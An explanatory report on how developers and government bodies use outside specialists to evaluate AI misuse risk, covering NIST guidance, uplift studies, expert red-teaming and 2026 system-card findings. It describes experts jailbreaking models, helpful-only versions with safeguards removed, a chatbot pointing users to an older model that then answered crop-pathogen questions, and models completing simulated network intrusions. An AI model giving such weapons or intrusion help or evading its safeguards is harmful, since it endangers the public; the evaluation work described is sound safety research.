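# Using Outside Domain Experts to Assess AI Misuse Risk

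## What a misuse evaluation asks and who carries it out

A misuse evaluation assesses how much an AI model could help someone who wants to do serious harm. Companies that develop advanced models run these evaluations, usually before release, and government bodies and independent groups do some of the testing. The models tested are foundation models, which are large, general-purpose systems trained on broad data. Their makers and others build them into chatbots, coding tools and other products. Evaluators check whether a model could help with harms such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual imagery of children or of real adults who did not consent to it.

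Much of this testing is software work, which developers have plenty of staff to do. But some of the questions concern virology, nuclear security, or how criminals operate. To answer these, a developer may need outside specialists, meaning people it does not employ who have professional knowledge of the relevant field.

### The basic terms

Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses an AI model to cause serious harm. The definition excludes accidents, such as a fire someone starts by following a model's bad advice. The fullest public guidance on assessing this risk in the United States is a 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. It covers only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources already allow.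 A model that recites an alarming chapter from a standard textbook adds very little risk, because people can already get the textbook.

Uplift is how much using the model improves a person's performance on a harmful task, or on a harmless stand-in for one. An experimenter can measure it directly by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Marginal risk concerns the world outside the experiment, and inferring it from uplift takes a good deal of further reasoning.

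Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or closing the accounts of abusers. NIST calls them "often brittle." A model trained to refuse a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it. The version of the model that evaluators test therefore matters. Testing the version customers use shows how well the safeguards hold, while testing with the safeguards switched off shows what an adversary would gain by getting around them.

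Several developers have committed in advance to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict the model. Test results appear, in varying detail, in a system card, the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards.

### From an answer to a harm

A harmless example is a beginner in a teaching laboratory using a pH meter, which measures a liquid's acidity with a glass-tipped probe. The readings keep drifting, so he asks a model what to do. The model tells him to rinse the probe with distilled water, blot it dry without rubbing, recalibrate the meter with two fresh reference solutions of known acidity, and store the probe in clean distilled water between uses.

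All of this sounds right to a layperson, perhaps especially the advice to store the probe in distilled water. A laboratory technician would object to that advice at once, because distilled water slowly draws salts out of the probe. Technicians store probes in a salt solution to prevent this. A beginner who follows the advice will probably get good readings that afternoon and worse drift over the following weeks.

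Now imagine an answer of the same quality about one step of a dangerous project. To judge whether it matters, an evaluator has to reason along a chain:

model's answer → usefulness to a particular actor → change in that actor's chance of success → harm

A practitioner has to judge the answer itself. The faulty sentence about the probe is as fluent as the three correct ones, so spotting it requires knowing how probes behave in use.

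How useful a model's answers are depends on who is asking, because a beginner would follow bad advice that an experienced technician would ignore. Evaluators therefore write a threat profile, which describes who might misuse a model, for which tasks, how, and with what harm. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST separates states from three illustrative kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some money and perhaps access to facilities, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise and few resources. Each kind is then assessed for its laboratory experience, time, ability to obtain materials, and skill in using AI models, including getting round safeguards. Little of this information is laboratory knowledge. Police forces and intelligence agencies hold much of it, and NIST suggests that government supply developers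 with suitable profiles.

The change in the actor's chance of success is harder to judge, because a harmful project usually consists of many tasks and a model helps with only some of them. Suppose a project has five stages, failure at any one ends the project, and a person working without a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. His chance of finishing is about 3 per cent. A model that raises his chance at one stage to 90 per cent brings his overall chance to a little under 6 per cent, which is nearly double but a rise of less than three percentage points. If he can't complete another stage because no supplier will sell him the material, his overall chance is zero with or without the model.

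NIST sorts such obstacles into technical barriers (such as laboratory troubleshooting), operational barriers (money, premises, suppliers who screen their customers) and motivational barriers (fear of being caught, or the belief that the task is too difficult to try). It expects models to help more readily with technical barriers than with operational ones. Estimating the change also requires a fair account of what the person could have done without the model. For example, the beginner with the pH meter already had the manufacturer's manual, which contained the correct storage instructions.

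The last link in the chain is harm. The risk from one type of actor is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage when it does. NIST names all three ways a model might raise that risk: a larger pool of actors, higher success rates and greater impact. Judging the damage requires experts in public health, medical countermeasures and disease surveillance. The number of attempts is hard to estimate because chemical and biological attacks have been so rare that the historical record gives only a poor baseline.

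A mistake early in the chain carries through to the final estimate and can make it too high or too low. A layman would pass the pH answer and so overstate what the model can do for a beginner. A technician might fail it outright, which would understate the model's usefulness if most beginners would notice the drift, open the manual and put the probe in the right solution.

### Four kinds of evaluation

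In an appendix on chemical and biological risk, NIST describes four common types of evaluation, including automated benchmarks and assistant task evaluations. Automated benchmarks are standard sets of questions, usually hundreds or thousands, that allow fast testing across a wide range of topics. In assistant task evaluations, evaluators ask the model for guidance that a person could act on, from the answer to a short, specific query to a complete procedure with many steps. Graders usually score the result against a written rubric.

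Expert model assessment includes expert review, in which specialists grade the model's responses for accuracy and feasibility, and expert red-teaming, in which they question the model as a malicious user would. Outside specialists red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with and without the model, and range from exercises at a computer to full laboratory work.

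The four methods can give different results for the same model. On a multiple-choice benchmark question about what liquid to keep a pH probe in between uses, the model might well pick the salt solution, even though it failed to mention it when the beginner asked for help. An assistant task with one point for each correct step would give the answer the beginner received three out of four, but a technician reading it would say that the one mistake ruins the probe. An uplift study that ended the same afternoon would probably show that the model had helped, while one that ran for two months might show the opposite.

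NIST generally rates uplift studies above expert assessment as evidence of what people can accomplish, because uplift studies measure this directly. It adds that laboratory uplift studies are the most expensive kind and raise safety problems of their own.

Hardly any of these evaluations test the harmful act. Evaluators can't responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen and count how many succeed, so they use substitute tasks, which NIST classifies by how closely they resemble the harmful act. A close match, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system, resembles it most. A safe proxy is a harmless task that requires the same skills, and a subtask is one step of the dangerous project. Two more distant categories are tasks that experts believe require similar abilities and tasks that are clearly easier than the misuse.

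The easy tasks are mainly useful for ruling danger out. If a model fails an easy task, it presumably cannot do the harder one, but if it succeeds, evaluators learn very little about whether it can do the harder one. NIST acknowledged that by January 2025 leading models often matched human experts on the easy tasks, so for many scenarios these tasks could no longer rule danger out. Each of the other stand-ins is useful only if it resembles the misuse closely enough, and NIST recommends that scientific and national security experts check whether it does.

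### The standing of the NIST draft

The guidance is voluntary and appears to still be a draft. NIST issued a first version in July 2024, took comments from more than 70 experts and published a second on 15 January 2025 with a two-month comment period, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The second draft was still on NIST's list of current drafts in March 2026, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't been finalized, because the list also included the superseded 2024 draft.

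NIST has since drafted separate guidance for two of the four types of evaluation, benchmarks and uplift. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the benchmark draft, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, to comment from 24 November 2026 until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

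### Who does the work

People in four different positions take part in misuse evaluations, and published accounts often call all of them "experts" or "third parties".

A domain specialist knows the field in which harm could occur. In the pH meter example, this is the technician, who may never have used an AI model. The work requires more than scientific knowledge, since a virologist may know nothing about how violent groups recruit, buy equipment or fail. NIST therefore considers a group of specialists most valuable when it has demonstrated expertise in both the science and security.

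A technical AI evaluator knows how to test models. She decides which tools the model gets, how to word the task, how many times to repeat it and how to score the results. Repetition matters because a model can give different answers to the same question. It might recommend distilled water one time and salt solution the next, and the technician who saw only one answer couldn't tell how often the error occurs. The evaluator can measure how often it occurs, but she might not recognize it as an error without the technician's help.

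An auditor examines the developer's conduct and claims. For example, an auditor might check whether the company ran the tests that its system card describes, and whether it did what it had promised when a result came close to a capability threshold. NIST lists evaluators and auditors under one heading, with the shared purpose of keeping developers accountable, but an evaluator can do a great deal with access to the model alone, while an auditor needs the company's records.

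A government testing institute is a public body with its own evaluators, and it can also use resources that private testers mostly lack, such as classified information about threat actors and staff cleared to read it. The American institute, part of NIST, was called the US AI Safety Institute when it wrote the misuse draft. NIST renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* gives a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

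In May 2026 this institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements allow government evaluators to assess models before public release and test them again afterwards. The institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements provide for testing in classified settings. Specialists from other parts of government contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce.

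The figure of 40 is not a count of misuse evaluations. NIST does not break it down by field, and it says the agreements also serve other purposes, including a clearer view of how the United States compares with its competitors in AI. The outside specialists in this arrangement are mostly government employees, who are independent of the developer but answer to an administration with an interest in the industry's success.

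NIST also reaches specialists in universities, companies and non-profit organisations through the NIST AI Consortium, which by May 2026 had brought together more than 280 organisations to work on guidelines and standards for measuring AI. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reported that one of the consortium's six task groups deals with chemical and biological security. Organisations can apply to join the consortium by offering expertise, products, data or models. CAISI, rather than the consortium, is responsible for the federal testing of particular models.

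## Why some judgments need specialists from outside the developer

NIST warns in its list of challenges that evaluating misuse risk "may require scarce domain expertise", and a developer may neither employ people with that expertise nor have access to them. A rich company can hire people with most of the technical judgment needed to tell whether a model's answer would work, and with much of the knowledge of what malicious actors can already do. But hiring gives it very little of the information that governments keep secret, and an employee can't offer the opinion of someone with no stake in the product.

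### Whether an answer would work

The technician in the pH meter example spotted the bad advice because of long practice with probes. Some of what a technician knows is in the manual, but the rest is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. For example, a technician learns through practice to tell a failing probe from a stale reference solution by how the reading drifts.

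Models have weakened part of this reason for consulting specialists. They already match experts on many of the easier written tests, and a developer who only wants to confirm a textbook fact can look it up. It is harder to replace a practitioner's prediction of what would happen if a particular person followed a model's answer in a real laboratory. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American non-profit partnership of researchers and companies, told NIST in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) that results on current evaluations correlate poorly with success in the laboratory, so a model could pass as safe because of a wrong prediction. The consortium was writing mostly about specialised models that design molecules and genetic sequences, but a chatbot's laboratory advice raises the same problem.

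Practitioners can make this kind of judgment from inside the company, and developers are recruiting them. In July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people who would work against misuse, in fields including explosives, nuclear weapons, financial scams and cybercrime, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026). OpenAI was offering a researcher on biological and chemical risks a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. In March, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) had reported similar recruitment at both companies. Anthropic's listings that summer also included a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) and a *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026), while OpenAI advertised for a *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*. Judging by the titles, many of these people will police users as well as test models, so the 32 openings amount to fewer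 than 32 full-time evaluators.

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* also suggests the limits of in-house hiring. It describes a well-suited candidate as having at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The job includes finding outside experts for the company to work with and managing its "bio bounty", a programme in which outside researchers submit findings for awards. An employee with that background can judge a great deal alone, but nobody is a practitioner in every branch of biology and chemistry. A developer might need a particular kind of toxicologist for only three days a year, which is too little work to justify a permanent post.

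### What people can already do

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds, so assessing it requires someone who knows what malicious actors can do without the model and where their attempts fail. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent it had made itself. The attack could have killed many more, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. In the article, the researcher David Manheim explains that the cult had not worked out how and where to release the sarin. A chemist who graded a model only on its help with making the sarin would have missed the stage where, by Manheim's account, the cult fell short. According to the article, most evaluations of biological risk test how well a model can guide someone through laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates such risks, says in the article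 that the operational side is "a little less well understood".

Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American research organisation RAND, describes the same three kinds of barrier as NIST and says they occur along the whole path to a biological attack. She says it is very hard to test the risk from end to end, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. Deciding which snapshots matter requires knowledge of the barriers. NIST points out that attackers may already have tools that are more useful to them than a model, and that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk more than anything the model can output.

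Developers can also hire people who know how criminals work. OpenAI's biosafety advertisement lists professional casework involving malicious actors as one kind of welcome experience. Developers also hold evidence that outsiders lack. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Such records show suspicious activity on one company's service, but they leave out people who used a rival's model or none at all, who make up the comparison group. A former investigator on staff can fill some of this gap, but her knowledge of criminal methods will gradually go out of date once she stops handling cases.

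### What governments keep secret

NIST says that information about some risks, including chemical and biological weapons, may be "closely guarded". Some of it concerns the weapons themselves, and some is threat intelligence, which is what police and security agencies have learned about the plans and abilities of particular groups. A nuclear engineer who leaves a government laboratory for an AI company still has her expert judgment, but she is not allowed to share the secrets she learned and no longer receives new reports.

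Anthropic's recruitment for its nuclear work illustrates the limits of in-house expertise. In a job listing that was online in July 2025, *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)*, the company sought someone with deep nuclear knowledge, skill in machine learning and the ability to work with classified information. It acknowledged that expertise in both nuclear security and machine learning is "a rare combination". The team already combined weapons expertise with engineering, yet it tested for uplift through partnerships with government laboratories and national security agencies. The listing doesn't show how well those partnerships worked.

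AI companies also recruit from the intelligence services, but Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reported that they do so to defend themselves against foreign spies. An officer who is good at catching insider theft may know nothing about which materials a violent group has failed to buy.

If a government specialist concludes that a model adds little risk but can't reveal the basis because it is secret, the developer and the public have to take the conclusion on trust. Access to secret information is therefore a strong reason to involve governments when that information would change the assessment, but a weak one when published research would answer the question.

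### Independence from the developer

Even an excellent in-house virologist may work for a company that loses money whenever a release is delayed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, treat domain expertise and independent assessment as separate reasons for using outside testers. They write that independent experts strengthen trust in the results by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". EBRC warns that some developers may rush an evaluation to release their product sooner, and it recommends outside evaluators who follow set procedures designed to keep them impartial.

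The opinion article *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) compares AI companies' weapons specialists with the inspectors who verify treaties. Inspectors answer to governments, whereas the companies' specialists answer to a board and a chief executive in a competitive market. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has 193 member states and deep expertise, but it cannot make an AI company submit its evaluations for review. The comparison is fair about whom the specialists answer to. It is less helpful about what they should check, because arms inspectors work from a treaty and, as Sofi complains, AI companies have no such international obligations.

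A developer cannot get independence by hiring, because employees are not independent of their employer. Outside specialists are not necessarily independent either, since the developer may choose them, pay them and decide what they see. Using outsiders also has drawbacks. Internal staff know the model's design and early results, so Ahmad and colleagues have them make the first decisions about which areas to test. They add that outside testing may be impractical where intellectual property or legal problems arise. Unlike the other reasons for using outside specialists, independence does not always call for a scientist. For instance, an auditor may not need to know any biology to check a company's records.

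### How the need differs between fields

How much a field needs outside specialists depends in large part on whether software can check that an attempt succeeded and whether the knowledge needed to judge it is public. If both are true, a developer's own engineers can do most of the testing.

| Field | Can software check success? | Is the needed knowledge public? | Where specialists matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
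| Computer intrusion | Largely, on a simulated network | Mostly | Building realistic tests and interpreting failures |
| Biology and chemistry | Only for written or simulated work | Much of the science, less of the practical skill | Predicting what would happen in a laboratory |
| Nuclear weapons | Seldom, where the right answer is secret | General physics, but not weapon details | Testing by government staff |
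| Child sexual abuse material | In part, but testers cannot responsibly produce the material | In part | Designing tests that avoid producing it |
| Fraud and persuasion | No, because success depends on a person's reaction | Mostly | Supplying real cases and running trials with people |

Computer intrusion is the field where software can do the most. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described how models performed on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It did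 so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

Nobody has to read a transcript to find out whether the data left the database. The runs are also fairly cheap, so the AI Security Institute can repeat the test and compare models from different companies. One run with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to the institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

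Experts still had to build the network by choosing its roughly 20 machines, planting the weaknesses and arranging them into a sequence. They included no active defenders and no penalty for setting off a security alert, so the institute says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, partly because models may be close to exhausting the simpler exercises. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab*, on AI in cyber defence, cautions that synthetic tests give only a limited picture of real use. The software counts completed steps exactly, but how much that count reveals about a real company's network depends on how the experts built the test network.

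People also supplied the figure used to interpret the score. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps, but it does not claim to have timed anyone doing so. For a separate set of shorter tasks, it timed experts on just over a third and used expert estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. A large error in the 20-hour figure would change the claim about how much expert labour the model had replaced, but not the count of completed steps.

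Failures also need interpreting. Mythos Preview at first could not complete the institute's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test showed little about its ability with industrial controls. Someone who saw only the score might have concluded that the model was weak at attacking them. The newer version later completed the whole exercise in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute also notes that a record of completed steps does not show whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

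A developer could employ specialists to do all of this building and interpreting. As an outsider, the institute mainly adds independence, along with the chance to run competing companies' models through the same exercise.

Biology and chemistry have no equivalent of the database. Software can mark a multiple-choice answer, but it can't determine whether a beginner's cell culture would survive the week. Much of the science is published, but some of the practical skill is tacit, and some information about weapons and attackers is secret. All four reasons for consulting specialists therefore apply, which may be why so much of the public discussion concerns these fields.

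When a developer writes a test on nuclear weapon design, its engineers can come up with questions but may have no lawful way to learn the correct answers. A physicist on staff can grade the parts of a model's answers that rest on published physics. For the rest, the developer depends on a government that is willing to grade them and share some version of the results.

Software can classify images, but a realistic test for child sexual abuse material would have the model produce what the evaluators want to prevent. NIST gives the creation of intimate imagery without consent as an example of a test that may be too dangerous or unethical to run, and when the images are of children, criminal law is also an obstacle. Investigators and child-protection workers can describe how offenders behave and help design indirect tests. There is less public guidance for this work. NIST's draft has an appendix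 on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse, but none on abusive imagery.

Knowledge about fraud and persuasion is comparatively public, since researchers publish on persuasion and fraud cases reach the courts. But a scam succeeds only when somebody believes it, and software can't observe that in advance. Another model could play the victim, though it may not be fooled by the same things as a tired person who has just had a convincing call from "the bank". Fraud investigators can say which schemes work and when victims become suspicious, but evaluators need human participants to measure whether a model makes a scheme more effective.

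### The objection that expertise is narrow

A virologist can say what a skilled person could do with a virus, but she is not an expert on terrorists and can't say whether anyone will try. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, as Transformer notes, yet the country's deadliest biological attack of modern times remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily make someone want to use them. This record is less reassuring about AI, because the fear is that AI will give those skills to people who already want to do harm, and the skilled people in the record mostly had no such motive.

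Specialists may also misjudge the dangers of their own field. Some may overestimate them because a career spent studying what could go wrong makes disaster easy to imagine, and those who volunteer to test AI models may already be more worried than their colleagues. Others may underestimate them. Someone who took three years to master a technique, for example, may assume that no beginner could learn it from a chatbot. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

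Guerra recalls being struck, during an early federal red-teaming exercise, by how creative, useful and fluent the models' answers about biological attacks were. She was well qualified to judge them, and she also describes obtaining information as only "one small step" on a long path. But fluency and confidence misled the layperson in the pH meter example, and they could also mislead a specialist reading outside her own narrow area, where she is partly a layperson.

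The usual approach is to put different kinds of specialists on the same panel. NIST values groups with demonstrated expertise in both science and security. EBRC proposed that AI researchers and biosecurity experts jointly review requests for public money to build potentially dangerous chemical and biological models. Some people cover more than one field. Guerra, for example, trained as a molecular biologist before she moved into security.

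A mixed panel answers the objection only if each member judges the part she knows. The virologist can say whether a competent student could carry out the model's instructions, an investigator can say whether the kind of group in the threat profile has ever recruited such a student, and a technical evaluator can say how often the model gives those instructions. If the chair instead asks all three whether the model is dangerous and averages their replies, each will be guessing about the other two fields. Even a well-run panel has little evidence where events are rare. An investigator who specialises in biological terrorism is reasoning from a handful of cases, most of which failed.

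## Specialists questioning the model directly

In expert red-teaming, a specialist chooses each question based on the model's last answer, so she can follow up on a worrying reply, which a fixed test doesn't allow. The method is particularly useful for new models and new abilities, when nobody yet knows what a good fixed test would contain.

### How a campaign works

OpenAI has run external red-teaming campaigns since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and Ahmad and colleagues describe its procedure. The company first lists its open questions about the model and the threat profiles testers should bear in mind. Ideally, each area of testing comes with a hypothesis about what the risk is, who would cause it and who would suffer. For cybersecurity, one suggested question is whether the model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in an attack. OpenAI uses these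 questions to decide whom to recruit. For GPT-4, it gave priority to expertise in the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own, while for DALL-E 3 it put more weight on experience with misinformation and bias.

Next the company chooses which version of the model testers will use and writes their instructions, which may cover the model's known abilities, its safeguards and the risks of most concern. In an exploratory campaign, testers can try whatever they like. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 uncovered gaps in its defences against misleading images, sexually explicit content and images of self-harm. In a structured campaign, the company fixes the subjects, the threat profiles and the format of the findings in advance. This makes testers' work easier to compare, but they are less likely to find something the company hadn't thought of.

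The interface affects the results too. Some testers get access through an API, which lets their software send the model many questions, but this is little help to a virologist who doesn't program. Others use the ordinary consumer product, which is closest to what a real user would see. Still others use a platform that shows several answers to the same question side by side, which makes inconsistent advice easier to spot.

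Testers usually record their findings in a set format: the question and answer, the type of risk, a severity rating and the reasons for the rating. The reasons matter because two virologists might both rate an answer "medium", one because it contained a mistake and the other because it was correct but already in standard textbooks.

Finally, company staff review the examples and decide whether each one breaks an existing policy, calls for a new one or is acceptable. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, and the company decides what to change. Staff can also turn the testers' questions into automated tests, which are cheaper to repeat.

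### What each version of the model can reveal

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, each of which leaves something out.

| Version tested | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | Which abilities are emerging | The model's full ability, and how the released product will respond |
| Pre-release model with some safeguards | Abilities added by later training, and how well refusals hold | How the complete set of safeguards performs |
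| Pre-release model with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | How well refusals and some outer protections, such as filters, work | How monitoring and enforcement respond to real users |
| Released product | How the whole system responds to an attacker | Problems that users encounter before the testers do |

An early model without safeguards may be less dangerous than later versions. It has not had the training that makes a model easy to use, so it may answer poorly even when it has the relevant knowledge. Developers therefore also prepare "helpful-only" versions of more finished models by removing the safeguards against harmful requests. These versions are closer to what an attacker would have after getting past the safeguards.

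Even a helpful-only version is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Anthropic used one for its expert red-teaming of Claude Mythos 5, which it released in June 2026. This version still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic judged that this did not significantly change its conclusions. It was also an earlier version of the model. Anthropic expected the final model to have broadly similar abilities but did not compare the two directly.

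Some weaknesses appear only in the released product. The New York Times reported in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that Claude refused to answer the newspaper's questions about a microbe that attacks crops, but suggested continuing with a previous version of the model, which then answered in detail. A specialist with access only to the new model would have recorded a refusal. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said the switch was intentional because older models were less likely to provide harmful information.

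Results can also depend on whether a tester uses an app or the API. Fable 5 is the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the general public with safeguards. When its filters catch a request, Anthropic's apps automatically send the request to an older model, while the API blocks it by default.

### Early campaigns at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Red-teamers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of representing data as ordinary characters. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this led OpenAI to test whether the model could encode a passage for another model to decode.

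Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month campaign in a single field, biosecurity. The company spent more than 150 hours with experts but did not say how many took part, so the average time per expert is unknown.

The experts and Anthropic began by defining what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. The experts then learned to jailbreak the model, which means wording requests to get past its refusals. They used a secure interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products.

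The specialists found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed information at an expert level. It did so infrequently in most areas they studied, but not all, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone could, though probably only slightly. It warned that serious risks might appear within two to three years.

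The company withheld the details as too sensitive, so outsiders could not check how it derived the forecast from the transcripts. The forecast's three-year period ended in July 2026. By then Anthropic was treating its leading models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make known weapons, which supports the forecast's assumptions about ability. But the forecast was about risk, which also depends on whether anyone tries, and The New York Times noted in April 2026 that a major biological catastrophe had not happened.

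### Specialists in the 2026 system cards

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon.

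To test Mythos 5 against these thresholds, Anthropic had internal and external panels of specialists question it about every stage of weapons development. The specialists scored uplift and feasibility on standard rubrics. The external biology team came from the consulting firm Deloitte. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of red-teamers or hours, although it gives team sizes for several related exercises.

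The chemistry specialists rated the uplift at or near the level of a specialist, and occasionally close to that of a world-leading expert. Two biology experts rated the model as comparable to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Deloitte's team considered it more capable overall than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Specialists also found invented citations, arithmetic errors and overoptimistic plans that they repeatedly forced the model to revise. Deloitte's team noticed that the model often carried out requests even after detecting a scientific flaw in them.

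Some of these judgments are stronger evidence than others. Anthropic reports that the attack scenarios the model produced under expert guidance were "self-graded" as largely feasible. Apparently the experts who guided the model also graded the scenarios, and they may have been inclined to grade them favorably.

A separate exercise used independent graders and a harmless task. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three pairs had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist pairs did better than all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and called the exercise the strongest single piece of evidence that the model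 might have reached CB-2.

With only six pairs, this evidence is suggestive at best. If specialists and generalists were equally good with the model, generalist pairs would take the top two places by chance one time in five. The result is consistent with no difference between the groups, as Anthropic suggests, but it could also occur if specialists still had a modest advantage. All six pairs had the model, so the exercise could not measure how much the groups would have differed without it.

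Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, in large part because of the specialists' findings. The company wrote that the red-teaming, the crop exercise and the model's strong general performance would lead it to this classification unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary. It described the automated tests as lending "some support".

The specialists' evidence on CB-2 was mixed. Several red-teamers said the model had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant, which counted towards the threshold. But reviewers rarely considered its ideas novel, and it tended to accept a user's plan rather than challenge it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but close to it, and restricted access to the model's most advanced biological abilities anyway. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision in this process.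 In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusions about a successor, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested pre-release and helpful-only versions of the model, as well as two versions with safeguards. The testing included written tests, longer tasks and manual evaluation, but OpenAI's summary does not give the number of specialists who took part or the time they had.

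A person should read even high-scoring answers, as one result shows. SecureBio tests whether a model can get round the screening that companies apply to synthetic DNA orders. Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both criteria. SecureBio's experts then read the response and raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability, so it remained uncertain whether the approach would work in practice.

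OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional pass marks for three new tests of biological prediction. For instance, it set a mark of 0.60 on a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledged that the marks were difficult to choose and expects to revise them.

OpenAI has two relevant levels for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches High if it could give meaningful help to a novice making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI treated Astra as High because it exceeded the pass marks on three of four tests, two of which may have become too easy. It decided Astra was not Critical because the model stayed below the pass marks on all four tests for that level. The outside experts therefore influenced this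 second decision mainly through the pass marks. Anthropic gave more weight to what specialists concluded after using the model.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI used specialists' assessments more directly in its decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* cited "expert assessments", alongside internal tests, as a reason the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that, in expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used a chain of them to run commands on the computer itself. OpenAI carried out these tests internally, so they were not independent. It also commissioned tests from Irregular, an outside security company, and concluded that Astra had reached Critical.

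### The dispute over chatbot transcripts

In April 2026, several specialists took their concerns to the press. An AI company had hired David Relman, a microbiologist and biosecurity expert at Stanford University, to test a chatbot before its release. He told The New York Times that one evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot described an attack with a modified pathogen, including how to release it and avoid being caught. He said it was answering questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company added some safeguards after his testing, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

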